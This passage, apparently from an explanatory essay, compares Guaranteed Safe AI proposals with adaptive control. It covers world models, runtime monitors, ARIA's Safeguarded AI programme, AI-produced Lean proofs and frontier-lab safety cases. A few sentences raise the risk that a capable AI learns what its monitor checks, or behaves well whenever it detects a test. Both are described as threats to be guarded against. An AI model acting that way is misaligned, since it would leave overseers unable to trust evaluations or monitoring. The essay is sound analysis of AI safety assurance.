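Their other main remedy is a conservative model. People are too complicated to predict, so the model lists a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for each of them. This avoids assuming knowledge that nobody has, but it can rule out useful actions. Suppose a self-driving car brakes at 5 m/s² with no reaction delay, and the model lets pedestrians run in any direction at up to 3 m/s. Someone standing a metre from the car's path could reach it in a third of a second. To be sure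 of stopping by then, the car would have to pass at no more than 6 km/h. The designer can allow higher speeds by assuming that people don't run in front of cars, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers tests, which also rely on assumptions. They further argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, while the verifier has to rule out harm along every route the AI might take. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through its weights in a form that no verifier can use.

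### Initial conditions and monitoring

Dickson argues that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues largely concede this in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. They propose to infer such facts from data and to treat the remaining uncertainty cautiously.

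Better measurement may not help much. In a system where small errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a hundred times more accurately extends a prediction by only 13 days.

Repeated measurement is more useful, and two of their suggestions rely on it. One is to approve the AI's operation for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The other is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a trustworthy backup system takes over, much as the conventional flight computers did on NASA's F-15. However, a monitor can detect only errors that show up in its measurements, and it must detect them before they cause damage.

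### Harms that are hard to define

Specifying that a robot must not hit anything is much easier than specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. People also disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

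A designer could instead use a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, for example that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. Such an AI might be safe, but it is hard to see how it could run a supply chain. A designer could also define safety for the whole system, for example by specifying that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

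Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is true of training, where developers have to choose what to reward. It is less true of evaluation, because people can judge one answer at a time without defining harm, though they may judge wrongly. A verifier can't use their judgements until someone has turned them into mathematics.

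### What fast computer-checked proofs change

Another objection concerns the verifier. Alfonseca and colleagues argued from computability theory that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. Results of this type show that no single procedure can classify every possible program correctly. They don't rule out designing complex AI systems without unintended consequences, although CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* notes that popular summaries read the argument that way. A verifier doesn't have to classify every program correctly, because it may reject any output that comes without a proof, including some that are safe.

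In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees were difficult in practice because they required highly specialised work even for simple properties of software. They hoped that AI would take over much of this work, and in mathematics it has. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. The new proof took 24 days and has 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes another large proof of this kind, which people had expected to take years.

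The work also exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and prove the theorem a different way.

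Control theory could benefit from this kind of checking. Lean would have rejected the step in which Sun and Zou applied a lemma outside its conditions. But it would have accepted a correct formal version of the 1980 stability theorems, because the theorems' weakness was that real plants don't meet their assumptions.

A proof about line (1) applies to an aircraft only as far as the equation describes the aircraft. Proofs about finite groups don't have this limit, because anything that satisfies the axioms for a finite group is one by definition. AI has made it much easier to derive conclusions from assumptions, but someone still has to find out whether the assumptions are true. The assumptions can also contradict one another, in which case any specification can be proved from them and the checker will accept the proof. This is a real risk if an AI writes a world model too long for people to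 read.

In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann makes the related point that as proofs get easier, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. Ammann also recommends certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check, and gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. The V in equation (6) only partly fits this description. A computer can check that inequality (8) follows from the assumptions, but nobody can calculate V for a running controller because it contains the unknown ideal weights.

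### Safeguarded AI moves to cybersecurity

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it when it started in 2024, and it is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

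The programme has since cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that new general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities.

ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems, which were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

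The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals included a separate track for adversarial evaluation.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. Modelling is nevertheless easier in the programme's new field, because source code is already a formal object. Ammann also cites a precedent, an American defence programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

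Verified software still has some of this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about the software doesn't cover. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A secure firewall limits what a dangerous AI can break into but doesn't make the AI less dangerous in other ways.

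### How far the comparison with adaptive control goes

Dalrymple and colleagues don't compare their proposal with adaptive control, so the following match is an interpretation.

| Adaptive control | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|
| Equation (1) for the plant | World model |
| Limit on the tracking error | Safety specification |
| Lyapunov proof | The verifier's guarantee |
| Region on which ε̄ holds | Circumstances in which the world model is accurate |
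| Conventional backup controller | Trusted backup system |

The comparison does not hold for feedback. A controller measures its error many times a second and corrects for it, so a rough model of the plant is often good enough. In the one-variable example with ideal weights, a reconstruction error of 0.1 leaves a tracking error of at most 0.02. Without the feedback term, equation (4) becomes e′ = ε, and the same reconstruction error can produce a tracking error of 6 within a minute.

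Feedback requires a reference and a measurable error, and a general AI may have neither. No instrument measures how much harm a piece of advice is doing, and the people affected may disagree about what the AI should have aimed for. A mistake in the world model can then grow unnoticed, as it can without feedback. The comparison works better for narrower jobs such as balancing a power grid, where operators know the target frequency and continuously measure deviations from it.

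People may also change their behaviour once they know how an AI system works, and a capable AI might learn what its monitor checks, whereas an aircraft's behaviour doesn't depend on what has been proved about it.

The AI verifier's task is easier than the controller's in one respect, because the verifier can reject a plan or program and wait for a better one, while a controller has to send some command at every moment. The verifier loses this advantage when the AI is driving a car, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system for such cases.

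### Safety cases

AI companies are trying a less formal approach, the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

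OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI would let any one of several senior managers veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse after release.

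A safety case can draw on evidence that a formal proof can't use, such as test results, expert judgement and records of past incidents. It doesn't need a mathematical definition of harm or a complete world model. But no computer can check that its conclusion follows, and its assumptions can be as hard to verify as those of a neural controller. For example, suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures share a cause, such as an AI that behaves well whenever it detects a test, both fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often.

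Developers can combine the two approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves ask developers for a safety case with quantified guarantees, based on theory, experiment or both. A proof could support one part of that case, as proofs already can in aviation software.

They also expect proofs to help parties that don't trust each other, such as rival states, because each can check a certificate for itself. OpenAI employs the managers who can veto its training runs, so outsiders have to trust their judgement. A certificate would reduce that dependence, but Ammann points out that outsiders would still need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system actually in use.
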